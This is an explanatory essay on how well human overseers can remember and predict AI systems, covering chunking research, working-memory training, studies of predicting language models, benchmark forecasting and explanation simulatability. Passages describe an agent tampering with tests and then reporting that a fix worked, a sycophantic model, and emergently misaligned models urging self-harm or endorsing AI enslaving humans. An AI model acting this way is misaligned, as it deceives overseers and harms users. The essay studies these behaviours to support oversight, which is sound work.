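*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports an extreme case of chunking. An experimenter read random digits at one per second to SF, a student with an average memory for a college student. If SF repeated the list correctly, the next one was a digit longer, and if he didn't, it was a digit shorter. With more than 230 hours of practice, he raised his digit span, the length of a list he could repeat in order, from 7 to 79. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) reports that he reached about 80 digits after more than 250 hours of practice over two years.

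For the first four days SF repeated the digits to himself, as most people do. On the fourth day he explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth his span jumped, because he had started to hear groups of digits as running times. SF was a good long-distance runner and knew what counted as a fast or slow time for many distances. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups, such as 896, could not be times, since no time has 96 seconds in it. SF later learned to remember 896 as a man aged 89.6.

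Before SF had added ages to his system, Chase and Ericsson gave him lists containing no running times. At first his span fell almost to its original level. He then found workarounds, such as converting 564 to the time 6:04, and finished the session only about 20% below his usual level. On lists of only running times, his span rose by 27%.

SF's working memory had apparently not grown. After three months of practice, his span for consonants was still about six. He also kept nearly all his groups of digits to three or four digits, and never put more than four groups together without adding another level of organization. A list of 80 digits makes at least 20 such groups, so he had to arrange them into larger groups. Chase and Ericsson called this arrangement a retrieval structure.

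### Long-term working memory

Most of SF's digits were not in working memory when he recalled them. In one test he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before repeating a list, and he forgot little except the last group of digits, which he had been rehearsing. After two years he could recall more than 90% of the digits from an hour's session.

In 1995, Ericsson and Walter Kintsch drew on results like these to propose a general theory of long-term working memory, in which experts store intermediate results directly in long-term memory and keep only the cues for finding them in working memory. If this is right, an expert overseer wouldn't have to keep a whole agent session in mind, because a few cues could bring back what the agent had done earlier. The theory also explains why interruptions do experts little harm. When the psychologist Neil Charness gave chess players another task between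 seeing a position and recalling it, their recall was only slightly worse.

Gobet (2000), in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, argued that the theory was too vague to test. Gobet helped develop template theory and so is not a neutral critic, but the complaints are specific. Ericsson and Kintsch did not define the long-term memory patterns their account relies on. They also used "retrieval structure" both for systems like SF's, which take months to build, and for the structure a reader builds in seconds while reading a sentence.

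The chess results also fit the theory poorly. Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that chess players have a retrieval structure corresponding to the 64 squares of the board. But masters can recall almost all of 25 pieces after seeing the board for five seconds, or 0.2 seconds per piece, while experts in the theory's other examples had at least a second per item. Masters also recall no more than 70% of the pieces on a scrambled board, even after studying it for a minute, though they should do well if they could file each piece under its square.

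Gobet agrees that experts store information in long-term memory quickly, and disputes only how they do it. Gobet thinks general-purpose retrieval structures matter for people who deliberately train their memory, as SF did. Delaney thinks psychologists may need both theories, or a new one to replace them, and notes that long, demanding interruptions do impair reading comprehension in people with low working memory capacity. The dispute matters for oversight mainly because the answer affects how much we should expect an expert to remember without having planned to.

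Good recall also doesn't guarantee understanding. Delaney describes an experiment in which a woman who had never played chess learned to memorize positions in 50 hours. This skill helped her put pieces back on a board but didn't help her play. An overseer could likewise learn to remember agent transcripts in detail without getting better at predicting what the agent will do next.

### Whether training enlarges working memory

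SF's practice gave him a better way to use the working memory he had. Commercial and academic training programs aim to increase working memory capacity itself, for every kind of material. One common exercise is the n-back task, in which a person watches a stream of items and responds whenever the current item matches the one a set number of places earlier.

In *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 87 publications, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) found that people improved on other working memory tasks immediately after training. They found no convincing improvement in reading comprehension, arithmetic, or verbal or nonverbal ability when the comparison group had also done some activity. Larger gains in working memory did not come with larger gains in other abilities, at least in comparisons across studies.

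*Can we enhance working memory?* (Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene, 2024), a later meta-analysis, covered healthy young and middle-aged adults and separated the kinds of task more strictly. Gains are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary.

| Type of task | Average gain | Where it would move an average person |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar to the training | 1.14 | 87th percentile |
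| Other working memory tasks | 0.18 | 57th percentile |
| Fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.007 | 50th percentile |

If people's capacities had a standard deviation of one chunk, a gain of 0.18 standard deviations would be less than a fifth of a chunk. The 0.007 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Rodas and colleagues found no sign that people who trained for longer gained more, which makes it less likely that the training was just too short. The studies averaged about 20 sessions, whereas SF practiced for more than 250 hours. In a 2025 trial, *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, 103 healthy older adults used either a commercial brain-training app or a comparison activity for three months. The app's users improved only on the tasks in the app.

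Au, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2016) disputed the critics' methods in *There is no convincing evidence that working memory training is NOT effective*, and defended their earlier meta-analysis, which had found that n-back training raised fluid intelligence. The critics had objected, among other things, that many of the studies compared trained people with people who had done nothing, so the trained group might have tried harder because they expected to improve. The defenders have some support on this point, because Rodas and colleagues found the same gain in working memory, 0.19, whether or not the comparison group had done an activity.

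Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found an average gain of 0.10 in adults' nonverbal ability, but *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (2017) gives reasons to distrust it. The five largest effects in that average came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group. In four of the five, the comparison group's scores fell, without explanation, by more than the trained group's scores rose.

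The best recent evidence for the defenders of memory training comes from *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It separates span training, in which people memorize and repeat lists, from updating training, in which people keep replacing old items with new ones. Updating training improved performance on span tasks by 0.176 and on abilities outside working memory by 0.120. Both gains are small but statistically significant, while span training had no significant effect on updating tasks or other abilities. The differences between the two kinds of training fell just short of significance, so the evidence that updating training is better is weaker.

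An overseer would choose this kind of training because following an agent requires constant updating, but the expected benefit is small. Spending the same hours on the agent's own transcripts would probably help more. This is a guess, since nobody in these studies trained for oversight, and it is based on how much larger the gains are on tasks that resemble the training.

### Possible chunks for a model's behavior

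None of these experiments involved AI systems, but it is plausible to infer from them that overseers could form chunks for a model's behavior, because that behavior has recurring patterns. In Chase and Simon's theory, as Gobet summarizes it, a chess chunk also brings to mind plausible moves and plans. If chunks for a model's behavior worked the same way, they would help an overseer predict that behavior as well as remember it.

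Typical plans are probably the easiest to learn. A coding agent may repeat the same four actions several times, from reading the error message to rerunning the test. An overseer who recognizes this as "fix and retest" can remember 20 actions as five cycles. If the overseer could predict a whole cycle as accurately as a single action, at 95%, the chance of simulating the full sequence without error would rise from 36% to 77%. This assumption is generous, because a cycle offers more chances for error than a single action.

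An overseer could also learn types of failure. Someone who has often seen an agent alter a test to make it pass may recognize the early signs, such as the agent opening the test file when the fault is elsewhere. The label "test tampering" would then help the overseer recall what usually happens next, including the agent reporting that the repair worked.

If a model's character is stable, it would let an overseer compress even more of the model's behavior into one idea. An overseer who thinks of a model as eager to please could use that idea to predict that it will agree with a mistaken user, praise a weak essay and accept a task it should decline. This is closer to a template than a chunk, since the details vary with the situation. It works only to the extent that the model is consistent, and an overseer who relies on one label may mistake separate habits for a single trait.

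Researchers have named some features inside models, such as the "rabbit" feature that Anthropic found active before the model began a line of verse. A name reduces a pattern among thousands of numbers to one word. However, an overseer can use the name only if software reports when the feature is active. The name is also a researcher's interpretation of what the feature does.

The closest evidence on how experts read long machine-generated records comes from programming. Altmann and John (1995), in *A Preliminary Model of Expert Programming*, recorded an experienced programmer for 80 minutes while she worked out what a colleague's program was doing. At one point she half remembered a detail she had seen six minutes, 28 commands and three screens of output earlier, and scrolled back to find it. On 17 occasions she went looking for something that had been off the screen for at least a minute.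 Her long-term memory served partly as an index to the record. An overseer with a saved transcript could use memory the same way, since they need to remember only that something happened and roughly where. But the study followed one person reading a program's output, and she knew both the program and its language.

### What it takes to learn the patterns

People form chunks only from patterns that recur. SF could use running times because any three or four digits have a fair chance of looking like one. If an agent approached every task differently, an overseer would find few recurring patterns to learn, however many transcripts they read.

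Learning the patterns also takes a long time. Gobet and Simon cite an estimate of 10,000 hours of practice to reach a high level of expertise in chess. SF needed only a few hundred hours, but his skill was very narrow and he already knew many running times. Overseers who program may have a similar head start, because they already know how people usually fix bugs. Few overseers will spend 10,000 hours with one model before its developer replaces it.

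Feedback also matters, and it has to be about the task being learned. SF found out after every list whether he had been correct. An overseer who approves hundreds of actions without learning how they turned out cannot tell which patterns lead to trouble. Since the woman who could memorize chess positions could not use them, it would make sense for overseers to practice the task itself. They could stop a transcript before the agent's next action, write down a prediction and then look.

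### When a case does not fit

A chess master recalls a scrambled board almost as poorly as a beginner does. An overseer would probably suffer a similar loss if an agent began combining actions in unfamiliar ways, for example after receiving a new tool or an attacker's instructions. Gobet and Simon found that masters keep a small advantage on scrambled boards, which suggests that an overseer's experience would still help a little, because parts of the new behavior would look familiar.

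Even positions from real games can cause trouble. Chase and Simon's master complained about games that looked "unreasonable" and about positions in the middle of an exchange of pieces, where it was hard to tell what was going on. An overseer who looks in on an agent halfway through a change to several files may have the same difficulty, even if the starting point and the finished work would be easy to recognize.

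Familiar patterns can also mislead. Delaney reports research by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet in which templates that chess masters activated early in their analysis could constrain their later thinking. An overseer's template for "fix and retest" would have a slot for the file that the agent edits, and a test file fits that slot as well as any other. The overseer might therefore miss an important edit to a test file, while a newcomer who had to study each action separately might notice it.

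SF could easily see that a group of digits like 896 was not a running time, which kept him from forcing it into the wrong pattern. An agent's transcript may contain no such sign that a familiar pattern doesn't apply. A new kind of failure can begin with the same error message and the same first edit as many ordinary repairs, so an overseer may not notice the difference until a prediction fails.

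## How well people predict language models

Researchers have measured how often people are right when they predict something about a real language model. These tests give more direct evidence of how well an overseer would predict an AI system than research on chess positions and digit lists does. The predictions ranged from a model's answer to one question to its future score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Most of the experiments on single answers used models released between 2020 and 2024, which were much weaker than current ones, and none of them asked people to predict what an agent would do next.

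### Guessing the next token

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of a text, and people can attempt the same task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues built an online game in which 60 people read web text and guessed each next token, seeing the right token after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players averaged 29% correct, while GPT-3, a large model from 2020, got 56% on the same dataset. GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, beat every player, including those who had practiced for hours.

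The players were at some disadvantage because they had not studied how the models split words into tokens. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably.

A second experiment measured perplexity, which is lower when a predictor gives more probability to the tokens that come next. A perplexity of 20 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Nobody can state probabilities for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so 54 people compared two candidates at a time, one from the real text and one generated by a small model, GPT-2-small. In principle, such comparisons are enough to work out the probability a person gives the real token. If there were only three possible tokens, and a person thought the other two were half as likely and a quarter as likely as the real one, their probability for the real one would be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%.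 By this method, people did worse than GPT-2-small. Part of the difference probably came from poor calibration, since some participants found the scoring hard to understand and all of them had to choose from 11 fixed levels of confidence.

The players in these experiments guessed what a human author had written, so their scores don't measure how well they could predict GPT-3. To test that, the researchers would have had to ask them which token GPT-3 would rank first, and count a guess as correct whenever it matched GPT-3's choice, even if GPT-3 was wrong. We can infer almost nothing about how the players would have done from the published accuracies of 29% for the players and 56% for GPT-3. With those accuracies, the players and GPT-3 could have made the same guess anywhere from 0% to 73% of the time, depending on how much their correct guesses overlapped and how often they made the same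 mistakes.

Still, Shlegeris and colleagues point out that we should expect a language model to draw on more knowledge about a text than its reader has. A person who predicts a model by asking what they would write themselves may therefore lack information that the model uses. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, describe how models' predictions have become less useful for explaining how people read as models have become better at predicting the next word. If models' predictions are moving away from readers' predictions, a reader's own sense of what comes next may be a worse guide to newer models than to older ones.

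### What people infer from one answer

An overseer who is deciding whether to give a model a task usually needs to know whether it will succeed, not how it will word its answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge this after seeing the model answer a different question. They call the relationship the human generalization function and write it as

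b(x | x′, f)

where b is the probability, in a person's opinion, that model f will answer question x correctly, given its answer to question x′.

To estimate this function, the researchers took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, one consisting mostly of exam questions and the other of problems chosen to be hard for language models. Online respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate, so the researchers ran the survey in stages and used the early responses to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates. They collected 18,972 examples.

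They then trained several models to predict, from the text of the two questions, whether a person would revise their estimate. The best was BERT, a small language model from 2018, with an AUC of 0.81. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random pair that led to a revision higher than a random pair that did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60. People's inferences about language models are therefore fairly predictable, though this result does not show whether they are accurate.

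People revise their expectations of a language model more often after seeing it answer a question wrong than after seeing it answer one right. BERT predicted, on average, a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For example, seeing a model get a basic question about color right was unlikely to change people's expectations about a hard chemistry question, but seeing it get the color question wrong was more likely to. This makes sense for human students, who can rarely answer hard chemistry questions without also being able to answer basic ones about color, but a language model's abilities may not follow that order.

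A stronger model can do worse than a weaker one on the tasks people choose to give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. If the user concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problems, it will get 67% right.

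To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight models' answers with BERT's estimates of what people would expect. For each question, the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first part rewards people's confidence in right answers, and the second rewards their doubt about wrong ones. A larger α makes wrong answers matter more. Setting α to 1 corresponds to a person who uses the model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, and setting it to 99 corresponds to one who requires 99%. The researchers then scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

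| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only 0.013 at the 99% threshold, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scaling also makes the score at this threshold close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, so making fewer mistakes barely improved GPT-4's score. The result better supports the conclusion that people were no better at foreseeing GPT-4's mistakes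 than those of Alpaca, a much weaker model. Judging by the scores, people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong.

People often predict how a model will do on one task from how it did on others in the same subject, which can mislead them. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks on the same dataset, and their broader expertise in a subject did not explain the variation. A model that estimates people's incomes well from census records could therefore be poor at estimating something else from the same records.

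A single success may not show that a model will succeed at the same task again. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of language models as tools for medical assessment, ran each of twelve models three times. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run. If such a model has a one-in-three chance of failing each run, an overseer who tries it once has a 67% chance of seeing a perfect run, and one who tries it three times has a 30% chance of seeing no failures.

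### Mistakes on easy questions

People also predict a model's success from how hard a task looks. To test whether this works, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave 32 models sums, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical tasks such as reformatting text (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, 2024). They asked people how difficult such questions were and used the answers to score difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. For example, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and unscrambling a 16-letter anagram scored 97.

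On average, the models answered fewer questions correctly as the questions became harder for people. They still made mistakes on easy questions, and no model in the LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty level. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones.

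An overseer who expects a model to do better on easier questions will therefore usually be right, but may wrongly assume that it will always answer the easiest ones correctly. Zhou and colleagues describe how a user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers may start to use it as a calculator, and then find that it fails at "Add 3913 and 92". Rewording the question slightly may produce the right answer.

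Earlier models often gave no usable answer to a question they could not handle, which at least warned the user. Later models, trained to follow instructions, more often gave a plausible wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check models' outputs, participants often accepted wrong answers to questions they could tell were hard. Errors were rare enough, and checking reliable enough, for people to use the models safely only on easy additions and many of the anagrams.

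The participants were mostly non-experts, and the study did not include reasoning systems or models that could use tools such as calculators. Current systems would make far fewer of these mistakes. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), all the models were close to perfect on multiple-choice questions. Their remaining errors followed a pattern that an overseer could learn. They clustered in questions that required reasoning about probabilities or involved changing scientific knowledge, and different families of models made the same mistakes on the hardest questions.

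The problems that are hard for people are still not always the ones that are hard for models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that, before a model had written anything, simple classifiers could extract information from its internal activity about whether it would succeed on a mathematics or coding problem. The difficulty reflected in this activity was specific to each model and differed systematically from human judgments of difficulty.

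Higher accuracy also makes the remaining failures harder to learn from. If a model fails in 2% of cases, an overseer will encounter one failure in every 50 cases on average, and can learn from it only if they check the answers well enough to notice it.

### Judging an answer after reading it

Overseers should find it easier to predict whether a model is right once they can see its answer, because they can look for signs of error. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in two main experiments. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

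In the first experiment, which used the models' ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated how accurate the models were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a random right answer gets a higher rating than a random wrong one. People scored about 0.59 with GPT-3.5, 0.60 with PaLM 2 and 0.59 with GPT-4o. The probabilities that the models themselves assigned to their answers, which users normally can't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

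Suppose an overseer has 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and time to check 200. Checking 200 at random would find about 20 of the errors. Checking the 200 ranked least likely to be right would find about 29 if the ranking came from the participants' judgment (AUC 0.59), and about 50 if it came from the model's own probabilities (AUC 0.75). These figures assume that the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

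The second experiment varied the explanations. People gave higher ratings to answers with longer explanations, although the length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave lower ratings to answers with phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers selected the cases in which such phrases matched the model's internal probability, people's ratings were better calibrated and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

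The overconfidence may come partly from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to more accurate models would look overconfident here even if their expectations were reasonable for everyday use. The choice of questions does not explain the low AUC, which depends on how people ranked the answers and not on how high their ratings were overall. Participants' lack of knowledge probably explains some of the low AUC. When they rejected a model's multiple-choice answer and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Experts might do better in their own fields, but overseers who rely on AI for work they cannot do themselves are in much the same position as these participants.

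### Predicting before the model answers

In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), a game by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, the player sees a question and its correct answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris", and enters the probability that GPT-4 will get it right. Because the player already has the answer, the only uncertainty is about the model. Carlini made the game for people to test their own confidence in what language models can do, not as a study, so it does not provide an average for people in general. Carlini also warns that the questions concern GPT-4 as it was at launch, and that later models probably behave very differently.

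An overseer with a perfect score in Carlini's game would know which questions a model gets wrong, but not which wrong answers it gives. Overseers also need to predict many things other than whether an answer is correct, such as whether an agent will ask for permission. Experiments like Hong and Roth's, in which people guess a "robot's" yes-or-no answer whether or not it is true, come closer to testing these kinds of prediction, though most of them are designed to test explanations.

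Newer, more capable models may be easier to predict in one respect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical method that infers a model's beliefs from some of its responses and uses them to predict others, such as how it will act on a probability it has stated. The method's accuracy fell significantly more for less capable models when it was applied to kinds of instruction or subject that were new to it. More capable models behaved more consistently across settings. But a person might not be able to find or use the same regularities as the statistical method.

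### Predicting what training will do

Overseers may also have to predict how further training will change a model. One well-known failure to predict this is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered by accident and reported in 2025. They further trained (fine-tuned) models on a small dataset of code with security flaws. Some of the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. For instance, they encouraged users to harm themselves or said that AI should enslave humans.

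Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing their work on emergent misalignment. In a follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Ed and Anna report that the responses showed the effect was highly unexpected. One commenter replied that fine-tuning naturally pushes a model toward anything that resembles the new examples, including other kinds of bad answer. This may be correct, but such an explanation is much easier to give after seeing the result, which is why it matters that the experts were surveyed before publication.

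The survey is good evidence that experts can miss an important effect of training, but it does not show how often they do. Researchers are more likely to survey colleagues about a result they already find surprising. In a fairer test, experts would predict the results of many training experiments, including dull ones, before anyone ran them.

How badly the experts did also depends on what they were predicting. After training on insecure code, one of the models, Qwen-Coder-32B, gave misaligned responses only 6% of the time. Someone who predicted that every response would be aligned would have been right 94% of the time, but would have missed the important change in the model's behavior. Ed and Anna later trained models on other narrow sets of harmful text, such as bad medical advice, and these gave misaligned responses up to 40% of the time. An overseer who had read the first study might have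 predicted that these models would be misaligned too, but probably not how often.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

People have a longer public record of forecasting how capable AI systems will become. Epoch AI, a research organization, analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. The respondents were far from typical of the public. The AI Digest, which runs the survey, recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. Of the respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

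| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

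On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but progress on Cybench was much faster than expected. Some of the forecasts look more impressive than they were when compared with the scores from the survey's opening. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organizers updated the reference figures several weeks into it, so later respondents had a much easier task.

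*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from several groups with about 18 months of actual progress. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly more progress than occurred.

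Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the same forecasting panel expected. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest group had forecast the same benchmark much more accurately months before Todd did, which suggests that the forecasts differed more because of how people judged the speed of progress than because of what they knew about the models.

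Todd blames two mistakes. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, and therefore set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that low scores tend to grow by multiplication. Going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small gain at the bottom of the scale can signal much larger gains soon after.

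The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, described extremely fast progress toward systems more capable than people. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%. But even this scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it predicted that the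 leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### Why forecasting a score is not simulating a model

A benchmark score is a success rate over many tasks, which is easier to predict than the result on any single task. SWE-Bench Verified contains 500 software problems, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, which left about 95 unsolved. Someone could have forecast this score exactly without knowing which problems the model would fail to solve.

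Forecasters also use different information, such as past trends, how much developers are spending, and which tests developers want to do well on. Some people in the AI Digest survey forecast low scores on Cybench because they thought developers would not want to advertise a model's skill at hacking. This prediction about companies would not help anyone work out what a model will do with a given piece of code. The models whose scores they were forecasting did not exist yet, so nobody could have studied how those models behave.

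Someone who knows a current model well may still be bad at forecasting the progress of later ones. An engineer who has used one coding agent every day for months might be able to predict when it will misread an error message but have no idea how fast its successors will improve.

None of these studies tested the same people on both tasks, so they don't show whether people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Some skills, such as calibration and attention to past rates, should help with both. But in the AI Digest survey, even skill at forecasting benchmarks did not reliably extend to related questions. The median respondent expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The median respondent also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological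 and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. Skill at forecasting benchmarks is probably an even worse guide to how well someone can predict a particular model's response to a particular input.

People tend to make opposite errors when judging current models and forecasting future ones. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues overestimated the accuracy of the models they were judging, while most of the forecasters Todd reviewed underestimated future models. An overseer could easily make both mistakes, by trusting today's agent with a task it will get wrong and leaving next year's agent with permissions that were safe only because earlier agents lacked the skill to misuse them.

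## Whether explanations help people predict a model

A language model's explanation of one answer may help an overseer predict what the model will do in other cases. If a model rejects a loan applicant and gives a short employment history as the reason, the overseer can guess that it will also reject a similar applicant with a shorter one. This works only if employment history affects the model's decisions and the overseer applies the reason correctly. Experimenters can test both conditions together by comparing how well people predict a model's answers with and without its explanations.

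### Comparing predictions with and without an explanation

People may predict a model just as well without an explanation, so Hase and Bansal measured participants' accuracy before and after showing them explanations. In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples of a model's inputs and outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. The explanations covered only the study examples, because an explanation of a test case can give away the answer.

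The rise in accuracy is the simulatability gain. A gain of two percentage points is a small improvement for someone who started at 60%, but someone who started at 96% has halved their errors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, adjust for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain that was possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

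NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An overseer who improves from 60% to 70% has gained 10 of a possible 40 points, so the NSG is 25%. Improving from 90% to 92.5% also gives 25%. An NSG of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative NSG means they made predictions worse. The measure becomes unstable when people already predict well. On a test of 100 questions, one more right answer adds 2.5 points to the NSG of someone who started at 60%, but 20 points for someone who started at 95%.

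### Experiments with simpler models

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students on two small neural networks, one that classified movie reviews as positive or negative and one that used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, the students predicted about 63% of the first model's outputs and 71% of the second's. Two of the five kinds of explanation clearly improved accuracy in some cases. Lists of the most influential features and their weights raised accuracy on the census model by 11 percentage points, and showing the most similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points.

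Even these two results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one in 20 would look statistically significant by chance. Most estimates also had a margin of error of around nine points or more, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller gains. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people predict a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated apartment prices using a linear model. The model had either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either the weight of each feature or only the predicted price.

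People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights. This may be partly because few people can keep track of an eight-part sum in their heads.

Seeing the weights did not help people notice the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The difference almost disappeared when the experimenters added a note pointing out the odd layout, which suggests that people had overlooked it among the numbers. An overseer could therefore become better at predicting a model's output and worse at noticing when the output is wrong.

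*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) studies explanations made up of if-then rules. The experimenters varied the number of rules, the length of each rule and the number of intermediate concepts, which they called cognitive chunks. In an earlier version of the work with 600 participants, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), length and the number of concepts both had significant effects. Naming a concept instead of repeating its definition did not, although the experimenters had expected it to help people answer faster. A new name may not work as a chunk until the reader has learned it well.

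*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations that highlight the parts of an image that affected a model's decision. In experiments with 1,150 people, how much these explanations helped people predict the model varied widely across three realistic scenarios, so an explanation method that works for one system may be of little use for another.

### Predicting GPT-4 from its own explanations

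Language models can explain their own answers. These self-explanations are much easier to read than a list of weights, but they can also be less reliable. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

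When readers used explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to infer how the models would answer other yes-or-no questions, their inferences matched the models' answers about 80% of the time. The experiment did not measure accuracy without explanations, so it cannot show how much they helped. The content of the explanations clearly affected what readers inferred, because the match fell from 83% to 38% when a model had to justify the answer it had not chosen. Explanations that people judged more factually correct and coherent were no better for predicting the model's other answers. Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the models easier to predict.

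Hong and Roth measured the gain for people in their cheetah experiment. In the first phase, 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In the second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634. The largest possible gain was 1 − 0.614 = 0.386, so

NSG = 0.020 / 0.386 ≈ 5%

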